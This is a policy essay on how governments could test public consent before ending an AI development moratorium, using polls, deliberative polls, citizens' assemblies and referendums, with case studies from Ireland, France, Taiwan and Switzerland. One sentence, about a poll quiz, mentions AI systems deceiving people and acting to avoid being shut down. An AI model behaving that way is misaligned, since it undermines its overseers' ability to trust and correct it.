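Whether a poll finds a bipartisan majority can also depend on the question. In the CBS poll, 41% of Republicans wanted companies to stop or slow down. In the Fox News and AP-NORC polls, 54% of Republicans said AI was moving too fast.

Support for a ban looks weaker when people can choose an option between a ban and no regulation. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from the AI policy think tank AIPI, found that most of the 1,007 likely voters it surveyed in June 2026 supported measures for deploying AI safely, rather than an outright ban or leaving companies alone. Mentioning a drawback probably lowers support too. In a poll that the campaign group Demand Progress published in *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025), 79% of voters wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, but 57% wanted more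 government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress". These are different demands, so the mention of slower progress may explain only part of the gap.

The 68% support for the Sanders–Casar bill also doesn't measure support for the pause alone. The bill combines a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a new regulator, and a voter who liked two of these and disliked the third could still have said yes. Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters a narrower question in September 2026, and 58% opposed companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026). The same firm had found 64% opposition a year earlier, but the difference doesn't show that opposition fell, because both the question and the sample had changed.

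Sponsors also choose which results to publicise and how to describe them. In the Institute's announcement, which Hardin wrote, its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure includes everyone except the 5% who chose development as quickly as possible. But 16% of respondents wanted companies to develop superhuman AI either as quickly as possible or through normal business processes, so the 95% includes about 11% who chose normal business processes, along with everyone who was unsure. An opponent of a pause could have publicised a different result from the same survey, in which 59% called competition with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI.

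Poll results differ even on who should decide. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, scientific organisations and government regulators ranked highest. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September 2026 poll in which voters in both parties wanted the American public to decide instead of Silicon Valley billionaires. That poll was for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against. The two results are compatible, since people may prefer scientists to the public and the public to billionaires. But a campaigner could use the first to argue against any consent test and the second to demand one.

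A poll that anyone can answer is worse than any of these because its respondents choose to take part, so nobody can say whom they represent. Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* reports that 46% of 1,787 readers who answered an online question wanted to stop AI development now, almost four times the share who chose stopping in the CBS poll.

### A question about resuming

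All these polls measure support for stopping, slowing or continuing AI development that is already under way. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast in 2026 has not said what they would want after a three-year halt and a favourable safety finding. None of the polls included a question about what would make people willing to resume development.

A few pollsters included a condition for ending the pause in their questions. In the summer of 2025, Verasight asked 1,509 adults about a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place". *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% were in favour, 16% were against and 17% were unsure. But Verasight chose the condition, and some of the 67% may also have wanted proof of safety, in which case they would still oppose resuming once the regulations were in force.

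The Future of Life Institute's poll allows a rough estimate of how a vote on resuming might go. Suppose experts confirm that developers can control superhuman AI and make it safe, and all of the 34% who were waiting for that agree to resume. Adding the 16% who already accepted development brings support to 50%. Another 16% gave answers that Bryson Gillette classed as ambiguous. To reach a 60% threshold, a government would need nearly two-thirds of them, while the 30% who said "never" would all still be opposed. This calculation assumes that nobody else changes their mind and that everyone who was waiting trusts the experts, which is optimistic. (The firm's summary puts acceptance of the less powerful expert-level AI at just under one in ten, but its tables show 17%, which fits better with the 16% for superhuman AI.)

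A poll meant to test consent could ask something like this, once the experts have reported:

> Since [date], the law has banned [kind of AI development]. [Expert body] estimates that allowing [the next stage] would bring a [number] chance of [harm]. It also estimates that keeping the ban for another [period] would delay [benefit] by about [time]. Should the government allow [the next stage] or keep the ban?

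People could answer "allow it", "keep the ban" or "don't know". The pollster would ask anyone who wanted to keep the ban whether something would change their answer, such as a lower risk, equal rules for developers abroad, a power to stop development again within days, or a guaranteed share of the economic gains. The options must include "Nothing would change my answer". If the public refused consent, the government could use these replies to decide what to work on. The replies should not count towards the threshold, because officials could then count refusals as consent just by promising to meet a condition.

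The order of the two estimates could influence people, so half the sample should hear about the benefit first. A drafter could also require the proposal to reach the threshold in each half separately. That would prevent the order from deciding the result, though an organiser could still choose a slanted estimate.

### Opinions formed on the spot

Careful wording cannot help if people have no opinion to report. The political scientist Philip Converse described this problem in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Researchers had interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people changed sides between interviews on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Their 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the 1958 answers should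 have been the better predictor. Converse concluded that a minority held firm views and most of the others answered more or less at random. He later called such answers non-attitudes.

Christopher Achen, another political scientist, replied in 1975 that vague survey questions caused much of the instability, and that people had steadier views than their answers suggested. A single poll would still be an unreliable test of consent, because a vague question about AI would produce the same unstable answers.

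Random answers pull a poll result towards 50%. Suppose 40% of people hold a firm view on resuming AI development and 80% of them want to resume, while everyone else in effect tosses a coin. The poll will show 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 62% in favour. If support among people with firm views falls to 70%, the poll will show 58%. Only the first result would meet a 60% threshold, and in both cases about half of the yes answers would come from people without a firm view.

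How far this applies to AI is uncertain. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 78% of Americans said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, and 67% said they had used it at least a few times. But in Gold's poll of 1,502 registered voters, AI came last among 13 issues ranked by how much respondents cared about them, although half thought it was moving too fast. Some answers in the Institute's poll were also inconsistent. Among respondents who worked in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and more supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both.

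The views of the best-informed respondents cannot show what the whole public would think if it knew more. Bryson Gillette scored people on what they knew about current AI. Of those with high scores, 72% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI or that it should be developed only after confirmation of safety, compared with 49% of those with low scores. The quiz partly caused this difference because it gave points for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, and people worried about AI are more likely to believe these things. By contrast, people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were overrepresented among those who accepted development.

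### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, proposed informing a sample of the public and then asking again. He began developing the method, the deliberative poll, in the late 1980s and held the first one in Britain in 1994, as Colorado Politics (2026) recounts. A deliberative poll is a survey of a random sample that organisers take before and after balanced briefing and small-group discussion. A forum on AI chatbots that Meta sponsored in October 2023 followed the method closely. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe its stages:

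1. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States and asked whether they would like to take part in online discussions. About a third said yes.
2. The organisers divided the willing people into 3,974 whom they invited and 1,502 who formed a control group, which would answer both surveys but not discuss anything.
3. Participants received briefing materials on 38 policy proposals, with arguments for and against each. An advisory committee had checked the materials.
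4. Over a weekend, participants discussed the proposals in small groups by video. Software managed the queue of speakers, encouraged quiet people to talk and intervened if someone was uncivil.
5. Each group agreed on questions, which panels of experts with competing views answered in sessions for everyone.
6. Participants and the control group took the second survey. In all, 1,545 participants and 1,108 people in the control group completed the process.

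The control group shows what would have happened without the discussion. Organisers calculate the discussion's effect by subtracting the control group's change from the participants' change. For example, people rated whether a chatbot should use someone's past conversations without telling them, on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). American participants' average rating fell from 5.11 to 4.15, a drop of 0.97 before rounding. The control group's average fell by 0.37, perhaps because of news or because the first survey had made people think. The effect attributed to the forum is therefore a drop of 0.60, which the raw figure would have exaggerated by more than half.

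A simpler design gives people the briefing without the discussion. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults on AI in the summer of 2025, giving each briefings and arguments on both sides before asking for a view. According to its report, *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, experts from each side checked that the arguments were the strongest in use. This design is nearly as quick as an ordinary poll, but participants can't question an expert or hear from a neighbour who disagrees.

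### How far discussion moves opinions on AI

In October 2025, Fishkin's Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on the proposals in a Colorado law that covers algorithms used for decisions about people in areas such as housing and health care. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The agenda included AI at work, consumer rights and the legal responsibilities of companies, but excluded generative AI, which is the technology behind chatbots and behind most of the systems that a pause would cover.

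Samples of this size can detect only large differences. If about half of each group supports a proposal after the event, the national participants and their control group would have to differ by about 9 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. For Colorado, the difference would have to be about 18 points. Comparing each person's answers before and after the event can reveal smaller changes, but a consent test also depends on the final percentage. With 202 participants, that percentage has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, which is too wide to test a 60% threshold reliably.

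Most opinions moved little in Meta's larger forum. Chang and colleagues compared participants with control groups on 36 proposals in each country and found statistically significant effects on 11 in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. At their 5% significance level, about two of the 36 in each country would look significant by chance. The clearest changes were about control of personal data. Spanish participants became much more supportive of chatbots using past conversations if users knew about it and could delete them, with an effect of almost one point on the ten-point scale.

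Small average shifts can still decide a vote. The average among American participants fell by just under one point, while opposition rose from 36% to 52%. A similar change in a deliberative poll on resuming AI development could lift support for a proposal past a threshold or push it well below.

Chang and colleagues argue that a view people hold after a weekend of counterarguments is a considered judgement, whether or not it has changed. That is reasonable, but if discussion usually leaves the overall figure where it was, a good ordinary poll would give the same answer for much less money. Nobody can yet tell whether discussion would leave the figure unchanged for a pause, because people may change their minds more about a risk of catastrophe than about whether a chatbot should tell rude jokes.

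A later forum suggests that discussion can bring out the conditions on which people would agree. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, at a forum involving Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were cautious about using agents for medical and financial tasks, but became open to it if there were safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it. Drafters of an exit condition need to know what conditions people would set, and a yes-or-no poll cannot show this.

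### Cost, delay and dropouts

Opinion polls produce results quickly. The Future of Life Institute published its results two weeks after interviews ended, and Data for Progress reported polling on the Sanders–Casar bill within a week of the bill's announcement. A national poll typically costs tens of thousands of dollars.

A deliberative poll costs many times more than an opinion poll, because organisers need a whole weekend of each participant's time, as well as experts, briefing materials and a much larger first survey. Only 9.4% of the people YouGov interviewed for Meta took part in the deliberation. At the American rate, recruiting 1,000 participants would take about 10,400 interviews. The event would probably take two to four months to prepare and hold. That fits within the six-month lead that Scher and colleagues give a country pausing alone, but only just if vetting the briefing leads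 to a dispute. Officials could save time by choosing the vetting committee and preparing most of the materials during the moratorium, then adding the safety finding when it arrives.

Nonresponse and dropout are problems for both kinds of poll. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists a response rate of 7.9% for its survey, which recruited from online panels that anyone can join. Pollsters adjust for age, education and similar traits, but people who answer surveys may differ from those who don't in ways that weighting doesn't capture. Deliberative polls require more commitment, so they lose more people. In Meta's forum, 61% of people who had expressed interest and been invited did not complete the process.

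Chang and colleagues checked for bias by comparing participants' opinions with those of the control group before the event. The two groups differed significantly on only one proposal in the United States, but on 13 of 36 in Germany. Everyone in the control group had also said they wanted to take part, so the comparison cannot show whether people who volunteer for a weekend about AI differ from the two-thirds who were not interested. For a consent test, organisers should also compare volunteers with everyone else in the first survey, and pay participants enough to attract people who don't care much about the subject.

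It is also unclear how long changes in opinion last. Meta's participants took the second survey soon after the event. Fishkin and colleagues found that about a year after America in One Room, a national deliberative poll in 2019, participants' voting intentions still differed from those of a control group. But this does not necessarily mean that their changed views on each policy lasted too. If support for resuming fell back below the threshold within months, opponents could fairly say that the public had never really agreed. A third survey after three months would test whether support had lasted, but it would add more delay.

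### Who writes the questions and the briefing

An ordinary poll is easy to manipulate if an interested party controls the wording. The 22-point gap between Quinnipiac and CBS is larger than the shift most campaigns could hope to achieve by persuasion. An interested party could also repeat a poll until it passes, or submit AI-generated answers to an online survey. Fixing the question and the polling dates in law would prevent the first two kinds of manipulation. The drafters would have to do this before anyone knows which wording favours which side, ideally when the moratorium begins.

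In a deliberative poll, the person who writes the briefing has more influence than the person who writes the questions. Participants spend hours with the materials, so leaving out one good argument could matter more than how any question is worded. Small samples add to this risk. Meta's American group had 393 participants, and in a group that size, changing 20 people's minds would move the result by about five percentage points.

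Advisory committees help, and outsiders checked the materials for both of the Stanford lab's company-sponsored forums. But a sponsor can still influence the outcome by choosing the subject. Meta's forum covered how chatbots should behave, but not whether Meta should build more powerful ones. After the event, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in all four countries, from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States and by nearly nine points in Spain. The increase may simply reflect what participants learned, but a company that profits from AI should not fund a forum on whether to resume its development.

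For a vote on ending a moratorium, supporters and opponents of resuming development should each write half of the briefing and choose half of the experts. A neutral editor could check facts and enforce equal length. Neither side should have a veto, since whichever side preferred the status quo could use it to block the event. The materials should be public so that people outside the room can judge whether the discussion was fair.

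### Whether an informed sample can consent for everyone

Suppose 45% of a national sample want to resume AI development before a deliberative poll and 62% want to afterwards, while the control group stays at 45%. If the threshold for consent were 60%, the government could announce that the public had consented, even though most of the public would still oppose resuming development.

Fishkin defends the 62% as what the public would think if it could consider the issue under good conditions. This is a strong reason for legislators to take the result seriously, especially if many of the 45% had answered more or less at random. But even if people would agree if they knew more, it doesn't follow that they agree now. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin similarly argued that a contract somebody would have signed does not bind them, although their reasons for signing may still be good.

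The political theorist Cristina Lafont takes the objection further in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). Participants begin as a fair sample of the public, but the more they learn, the less they resemble the people they are supposed to represent. Everyone else would have to defer to conclusions they had not reached themselves. An ordinary poll also leaves out almost everybody, but it at least reports opinions that the rest of the country shares.

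One response is to let everyone deliberate. In 2004 Bruce Ackerman and Fishkin proposed Deliberation Day, on which citizens across the United States would meet in small groups a few weeks before a national election. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes this as a massive undertaking that would probably need legislation and its own institutions, and suggests that automated moderators like those used in Meta's forum could make it realistic to include more people. Software could replace thousands of trained moderators, but organizers would still have to persuade people to attend. Wide media coverage of a smaller event is easier to arrange and would let other citizens hear the arguments that had changed participants' minds.

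A drafter could also require support from both groups, for example from 60% of participants after discussion and more than half of a large control group. Meeting the first threshold would show that the proposal survives scrutiny, and meeting the second would show that people who did not attend broadly accept it. In the example above, the proposal would fail, and the government would have to try to persuade the rest of the country with the arguments that had persuaded the participants. If support in the control group later passed 50%, a citizen who had opposed resuming development would have much better reason to accept the decision than if a few hundred strangers had made it over a weekend.

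## Asking a citizens' assembly, with or without a referendum

Members of a citizens' assembly, usually 40 to 200 people, spend weeks or months writing their own recommendations, whereas participants in a deliberative poll answer questions that somebody else has written. If a government asked an assembly about resuming AI development, the members could approve it, reject it, or approve it subject to conditions that no pollster had thought of. DemocracyNext, an organisation that helps governments set up assemblies, says that over 1,000 assemblies and similar citizens' panels have been held worldwide, but admits that they are slow, expensive and hard to scale up.

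### From the invitation to the final vote

Choosing people by lottery, or sortition, normally takes two stages. According to DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, organisers often begin by inviting between 10,000 and 30,000 people at random. They then hold a second lottery among those who accept, balanced so that the final group resembles the population. Balancing is necessary because few people accept, and those who do are not typical.

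The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives figures for each stage of selection for a 2025 assembly in French-speaking Switzerland. The center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 people. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire, and 177 (about 2.5% of those invited) were willing and free to attend all four days. Graduates made up 44% of the people who answered and 49% of the volunteers. The organisers set each volunteer's chance of selection to bring the group as close as possible to targets for age, sex, education and political views, then drew lots. Graduates made up 37.5% of the final 40 members.

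Balancing an assembly, like weighting a poll, corrects only for the traits that organisers measure. Suppose 30% of the public fear a catastrophe from AI and are twice as likely as everyone else to volunteer. They would make up 46% of the volunteers, and balancing by age, sex and education would hardly change that share unless the fear varied with those traits. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, dealt with a similar problem by asking volunteers how concerned they were about climate change and balancing the members on that too. Organisers of an AI assembly could ask volunteers whether they currently favour resuming development and choose members whose answers match a separate national poll.

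Members question experts and interest groups, then work in small groups led by neutral facilitators. In Switzerland, the members first agreed on rules such as equal speaking time. They sorted their concerns into eight categories, narrowed these to five issues, and wrote objectives and proposals for each. Everyone then debated the proposals together while organisers edited the text on a large screen.

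DemocracyNext's *During the assembly* advises organisers to show the draft to the commissioning body and to interest groups, who may comment on its clarity. Members keep the final say over the wording, then vote on each recommendation, which needs 75–80% support to enter the final report. This threshold suits a long list of policies, because the less popular ones can drop out without much harm, but it is less suited to a decision on resuming AI development. If 70% of members wanted to resume and 30% wanted to keep the pause, neither recommendation would reach the report, so the exit condition would have to state in advance what that result meant.

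The members of a citizens' assembly control only the last stages of the process. In a handbook for the United Nations Democracy Fund, the Australian foundation newDemocracy (2018) leaves the question, the timetable, the size of the assembly and the information to the project's owner, usually a government. It gives recruitment and oversight to a separate project team. Both the owner and the project team could therefore influence a decision on AI.

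| Stage | Who usually controls it | How they could tilt a decision on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Commissioning government | Ask how to resume development, but not whether to |
| Lottery | Project team or a polling company | Fill empty seats with acquaintances |
| Evidence | Project team, sometimes with an advisory group | Invite experts mainly from one side |
| Discussion | Facilitators | Let confident members dominate |
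| Drafting | Members, with facilitators' help | Soften a refusal into a list of concerns |
| Final ballot | Members, under the organisers' rules | Combine popular and unpopular measures in one vote |
| Response | Commissioning government | Adopt only the recommendations it likes |

An assembly is also too small to measure support precisely. Suppose the threshold is 60%, and 55% of citizens would favour resuming development if they all went through the process. A random assembly of 100 people would reach the threshold by chance about 18% of the time. If 65% of citizens would favour resuming, the assembly would fall short about one time in eight. An assembly is therefore better at working out conditions than at deciding whether support has reached a threshold.

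### Ireland's abortion referendum

Ireland combined an assembly with a referendum. In July 2016 its parliament voted to set up an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair, the Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy. The first of its five topics was the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, which voters had approved in 1983 and which only a referendum could remove. Members spent five weekends on it between November 2016 and April 2017. In secret ballots, 87% voted against keeping the ban in full, and 64% recommended allowing abortion without requiring a reason, though most of that group wanted a limit on the length of the pregnancy.

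The government did not have to accept the assembly's recommendations. A parliamentary committee examined them in the autumn of 2017 and supported most of them. Ministers then published an outline of the law they would introduce if voters removed the ban on abortion, so that people knew what a yes vote would lead to. DemocracyNext notes that the assembly's members had proposed changes to legislation as well as a referendum. On 25 May 2018, 66.4% of voters chose to remove the ban, on a turnout of 64%, and abortion services began the following January.

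The referendum gave the result an authority that the assembly could not. More than two million people voted in it, compared with fewer than 100 in the assembly, and those who lost had taken part on the same terms as everyone else. The referendum also allowed the proposal to pass with 64% support in the assembly, where DemocracyNext's threshold of 75–80% would have ruled it out.

It is less clear that the assembly changed many voters' minds. In an exit poll for RTÉ, the national broadcaster, about three-quarters of voters said their view of abortion had not changed in the previous five years. The assembly probably mattered more to politicians, who had avoided the subject for decades and could now point to a detailed plan made by ordinary citizens. Legislators afraid to vote for or against resuming AI development might find a similar plan useful.

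Proposals that begin in an assembly do not always pass a referendum, as the defeat of British Columbia's electoral reform showed. In March 2024 Irish voters rejected two constitutional amendments that grew out of a later assembly on gender equality, with 68% voting against one and 74% against the other. The government had rewritten the proposals, and the one on care was weaker than the assembly's version, so the defeat is weak evidence of what voters thought of the original recommendations. An exit condition that requires both an assembly and a referendum should therefore specify who writes the ballot question and bar the government from substituting its own version.

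### France's climate convention

French president Emmanuel Macron promised to send a citizens' assembly's proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to put them into effect by regulation, but he did not pass them on unchanged. He had set up the assembly, the Citizens' Convention for Climate, after the yellow vest protests, which began over fuel taxes. He asked 150 people chosen by lottery how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a socially just way. They met over seven weekends between October 2019 and June 2020 and made 149 proposals.

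He rejected three of them within days, including a 4% tax on dividends and a lower speed limit on motorways. Ministers weakened or dropped others while drafting the climate law that parliament passed in 2021. Estimates of the share implemented differ mainly because some count weakened proposals. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of governing AI through assemblies, puts it at more than 60%, whereas the French environmental news site Reporterre found that the government had taken up only 10% unchanged by March 2021. The convention's members rated the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average.

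Macron had some democratic grounds for refusing, because he was accountable to the public and most of the public disagreed with the assembly's members. In a June 2020 Odoxa poll, about three-quarters of respondents opposed the lower speed limit. His mistake was to promise not to choose between the members' proposals. He also promised a referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution, but both houses of parliament first had to approve the same text. They could not agree on the wording, and the government abandoned the plan in July 2021.

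Consulting a citizens' assembly and then ignoring its recommendations can do more damage than not consulting one. Van Dijk and Lefevere tested this with 3,102 people in Belgium in *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?* (2023). Respondents read about a decision that politicians had made either alone or after consulting an assembly. Support for the political system was higher than with no assembly when the politicians adopted the recommendations in full, and lower when they ignored them.

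DemocracyNext's *Before the assembly* advises governments to commit publicly to responding to an assembly's recommendations or acting on them. A government that wants to keep the final decision on AI should promise only to publish a reasoned response by a fixed date. If it promises to follow the recommendations, the law that creates the moratorium should make that promise binding, because a president cannot guarantee that a legislature will cooperate.

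### What assemblies on AI have discussed

No one appears to have asked a citizens' assembly whether to halt or resume frontier AI development. The assemblies on AI held so far have dealt with how people and governments use it.

Taiwan held a citizens' assembly in 2024, after scammers filled social media with fake advertisements impersonating well-known people. Audrey Tang, then the minister for digital affairs, had text messages sent to 200,000 random phone numbers asking what to do. The ministry chose 447 people to deliberate in groups of ten, and by Tang's account, members had to persuade the other nine before an idea could go further. An AI model combined the proposals from the 44 groups, and Tang reports that 85% of members agreed with the result, while the others said they could live with it. Legislation followed, and impersonation advertisements fell by 94% within a year.

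These figures come from the minister who convened the assembly, and the fall in scams presumably owes more to the law itself than to the consultation behind it. Scam advertisements also have few defenders, so agreement was easier to reach than it would be on frontier AI. But the ministry acted on the results quickly and repeated the method. Tang describes a further assembly on the public sector's use of AI and says the ministry now consults the people affected by each category of AI risk.

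Snohomish County, Washington, asked 40 residents how its departments should use AI. They met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. A county can act on advice about its own departments, but it could not act on a recommendation to pause frontier training because it has no power over the companies that do it.

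The Swiss assembly of November 2025 had a broader subject, and its members chose the issues. Their 20 proposals included a federal AI office, a label for human-made work, an independent body to audit AI for ethical compliance, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. None of the proposals was about halting or resuming frontier development, although 63% of the 734 people surveyed beforehand were very or extremely worried that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. The members came closest in their general message, where they called AI a "good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on its power to make decisions autonomously.

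The omission may be because members worried about losing control of AI but thought Switzerland could do little about it, or because they heard too little about the subject to write a proposal. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center gave the introductory talk and was one of two experts the organisers named for the second day's hearings. The center also organised and hosted the assembly, and funded it jointly with a foundation. One of the final proposals was for lasting public funding of AI research, with EPFL as an example of a possible recipient. On average, members said they saw AI more favourably by the end.

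None of this proves that the center was biased. Members rated its neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and people often become less wary of a technology as they learn about it. But members can judge only the arguments they hear, so an institution that does AI research should not host an assembly that decides whether AI development resumes, however fair its staff are.

*World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses doubt that AI safety would come up unprompted in most assemblies outside a few countries. It also warns about holding an assembly too early. A world climate assembly in the early 1970s might have decided that air pollution was important and climate change could wait, and politicians could have quoted that answer for decades. An assembly on resuming AI development would not depend on the topic coming up unprompted, because members would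 be asked about it directly. It could reduce the risk of a premature answer by meeting only after the safety finding, and again if the evidence changes.

### A world assembly as a witness

Tang has since proposed a much larger role for assemblies. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) drew on a long tradition of public participation to argue for a global assembly on AI. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale who has advised on several assemblies. In September 2026, eleven days after Amodei's call to slow down, Tang and Landemore (2026) argued in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that such an assembly could help rival companies and governments slow down together.

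Some writers describe the AI race as a stag hunt, a situation that game theorists named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and then the others go hungry. They would all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay. In AI development, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is the lead that one company or country gains by racing.

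Whether a country is better off slowing down can depend on how much it trusts its rival to do the same. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of two countries, racing is worth 4 whatever the rival does, and slowing down while the rival races is worth nothing. If a country thinks the rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 10*p* on average, which is better than racing if *p* is above 40%. Nobody has to force either country to slow down, but each needs good evidence about what the other will do.

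Landemore and Tang say this evidence needs verification and a witness all parties believe. The outside evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit could provide some verification. But if the companies engage the evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves, a rival government has little reason to trust the findings. Landemore and Tang therefore propose an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both governments and AI companies.

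The argument assumes that the race is a stag hunt. If a government believes that racing while its rival slows down would bring a decisive victory worth 12, more than the shared slowdown, then racing gives it the better result whatever the rival does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and even a perfectly trustworthy witness would not change it. Trump's remark that whoever wins with AI wins suggests that he sees the race roughly this way. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. A safety finding that both governments accepted could persuade them of this, but an assembly of ordinary citizens probably could not do so alone.

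It is also unclear what the assembly would witness. A hundred people chosen by lottery cannot tell whether a data center in Texas or Inner Mongolia is carrying out a forbidden training run. That would take inspectors and monitoring equipment. The assembly could decide, in place of the companies, how much risk is acceptable. It could also choose the evaluators or publicly accuse a government of ignoring them. These are useful jobs, but rivals would still have to trust the inspectors first.

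An assembly chosen in proportion to population would draw about 17 of every 100 members from China, which would raise the same difficulty as a Chinese referendum. Organisers would need the Chinese government's permission to recruit these members openly, and the members might not be free to disagree with it. If they were left out, the government would have an easy reason to reject the assembly's decisions.

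Critics could also question the neutrality of the people proposing the assembly. In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026), Tang recalls signing the 2023 statement that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. An opponent of a pause might not want a signatory to choose the experts, and a supporter might object to Landemore, who advised a 2023 OpenAI programme on democratic input. Neither fact discredits the idea, but both are reasons for someone else to run the assembly.

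Landemore herself admitted the problem of time a month earlier, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. If there were a few years to spare, she wrote, the right approach would be in-person meetings in as many countries as possible, leading to a global assembly and ideally local referendums. Because there may not be, she would start with a much faster consultation through AI chatbots and add the assemblies later. The resulting principles would have the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments lose some reputation by violating. That may be enough for a statement of what AI is for, but an exit condition needs an answer that changes what developers may legally do on a particular day.

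### Whether anyone could hold one

Volunteers and non-profit groups showed in 2021 that a global assembly is possible on a small scale. Their Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis had 100 members from 49 countries. The organisers picked 100 places by a computer lottery that favoured densely populated areas. Local groups then recruited several candidates near each place, and a second lottery chose members who together resembled the world's population in sex, age, education and views on climate change. Many members had little money, and some had little schooling. Local hosts supplied internet connections and interpreting.

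The members deliberated online for 68 hours over 11 weeks and wrote a declaration, which they presented at the United Nations climate conference in Glasgow. The declaration had little visible effect on the negotiations. No government had agreed to act on it, and the organisers had designed the process too late for it to become part of the conference. So the Global Assembly is good evidence that organisers can recruit ordinary people worldwide and help them work together, but not that governments would obey the result, or that the process could withstand a determined attempt to influence members with trillions of dollars at stake.

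The European Union has more official experience running citizens' panels across languages. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* reports that EU institutions have completed ten panels, with around 2,000 randomly selected citizens in total. But EU member states share a parliament, courts and a legal order, which the United States and China do not.

Attempts to make a world assembly permanent have moved slowly. In early 2024 Landemore described plans to launch one at that September's UN Summit of the Future, but the pact governments adopted there did not create it. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make public deliberation part of international AI governance, was still holding workshops in September 2026 to design a toolkit for community assemblies. A treaty that relied on a world assembly to end a moratorium would therefore also have to create the assembly.

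### Why people outside the room should accept the result

Cristina Lafont's objection to informed samples is more serious for an assembly, whose members write the policy as well as judge it. She thinks people in a democracy should be able to see the laws they live under as laws they have reason to accept. Relying on representatives can be compatible with this, because voters can pick one who shares their views and remove one who disappoints them. Voters can't pick an assembly's members for their views or vote them out, so obeying the assembly would be what Lafont calls blind deference.

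Lafont objects to letting citizens' assemblies decide, even when their members are chosen by lottery, because the members' views change as they deliberate. If they split 64 to 36, as Ireland's assembly did on one question, a citizen who did not take part can't know which group they would have joined. She is happy for assemblies to inform voters, warn them about neglected problems or challenge a majority's view.

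Landemore replies in *Open Democracy* (2020) that elections exclude people too. Hardly anyone becomes a legislator, and those who do tend to be richer, better connected and more ambitious than their voters. A lottery gives everyone an equal chance of helping to make the law. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks elections are more equal, but it does not answer Lafont's complaint about accountability, because an equal chance of becoming a member gives people no control over the members who are chosen.

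Defenders of assemblies also point to juries, whose verdicts most people accept without having heard the evidence. But jurors apply an existing law to one defendant, and a higher court can often correct a wrongful conviction. A decision to resume developing superintelligence would apply to everyone and might be impossible to correct.

The political scientists Mark Warren and John Gastil suggest a more modest role. Busy people cannot study every issue, so they can reasonably use an assembly as a guide if its members had good information and nothing to gain. Oregon has used a similar process since 2010. Before a referendum, a panel of around 20 voters studies the proposal and writes a page of findings, which the state prints in the pamphlet it sends to voters. Lafont could accept this, since the panel only gives advice.

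Some supporters of citizens' assemblies accept that assemblies are not enough on their own. In a conversation about AI policy, Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Tang discussed using assemblies to involve far more people. Tang said they should be one of three methods used at the same time, because most people would never be chosen for an assembly and would need other ways to take part, including direct votes.

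The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* argues that researchers concentrate too much on temporary groups, such as assemblies, and should study the lasting publics through which people influence politics. These publics matter after consent as well as before it. An assembly might agree to resume development only on condition that inspectors can stop it again. Once the assembly disbanded, parties, unions, campaigners and journalists would have to notice if the government weakened the inspections.

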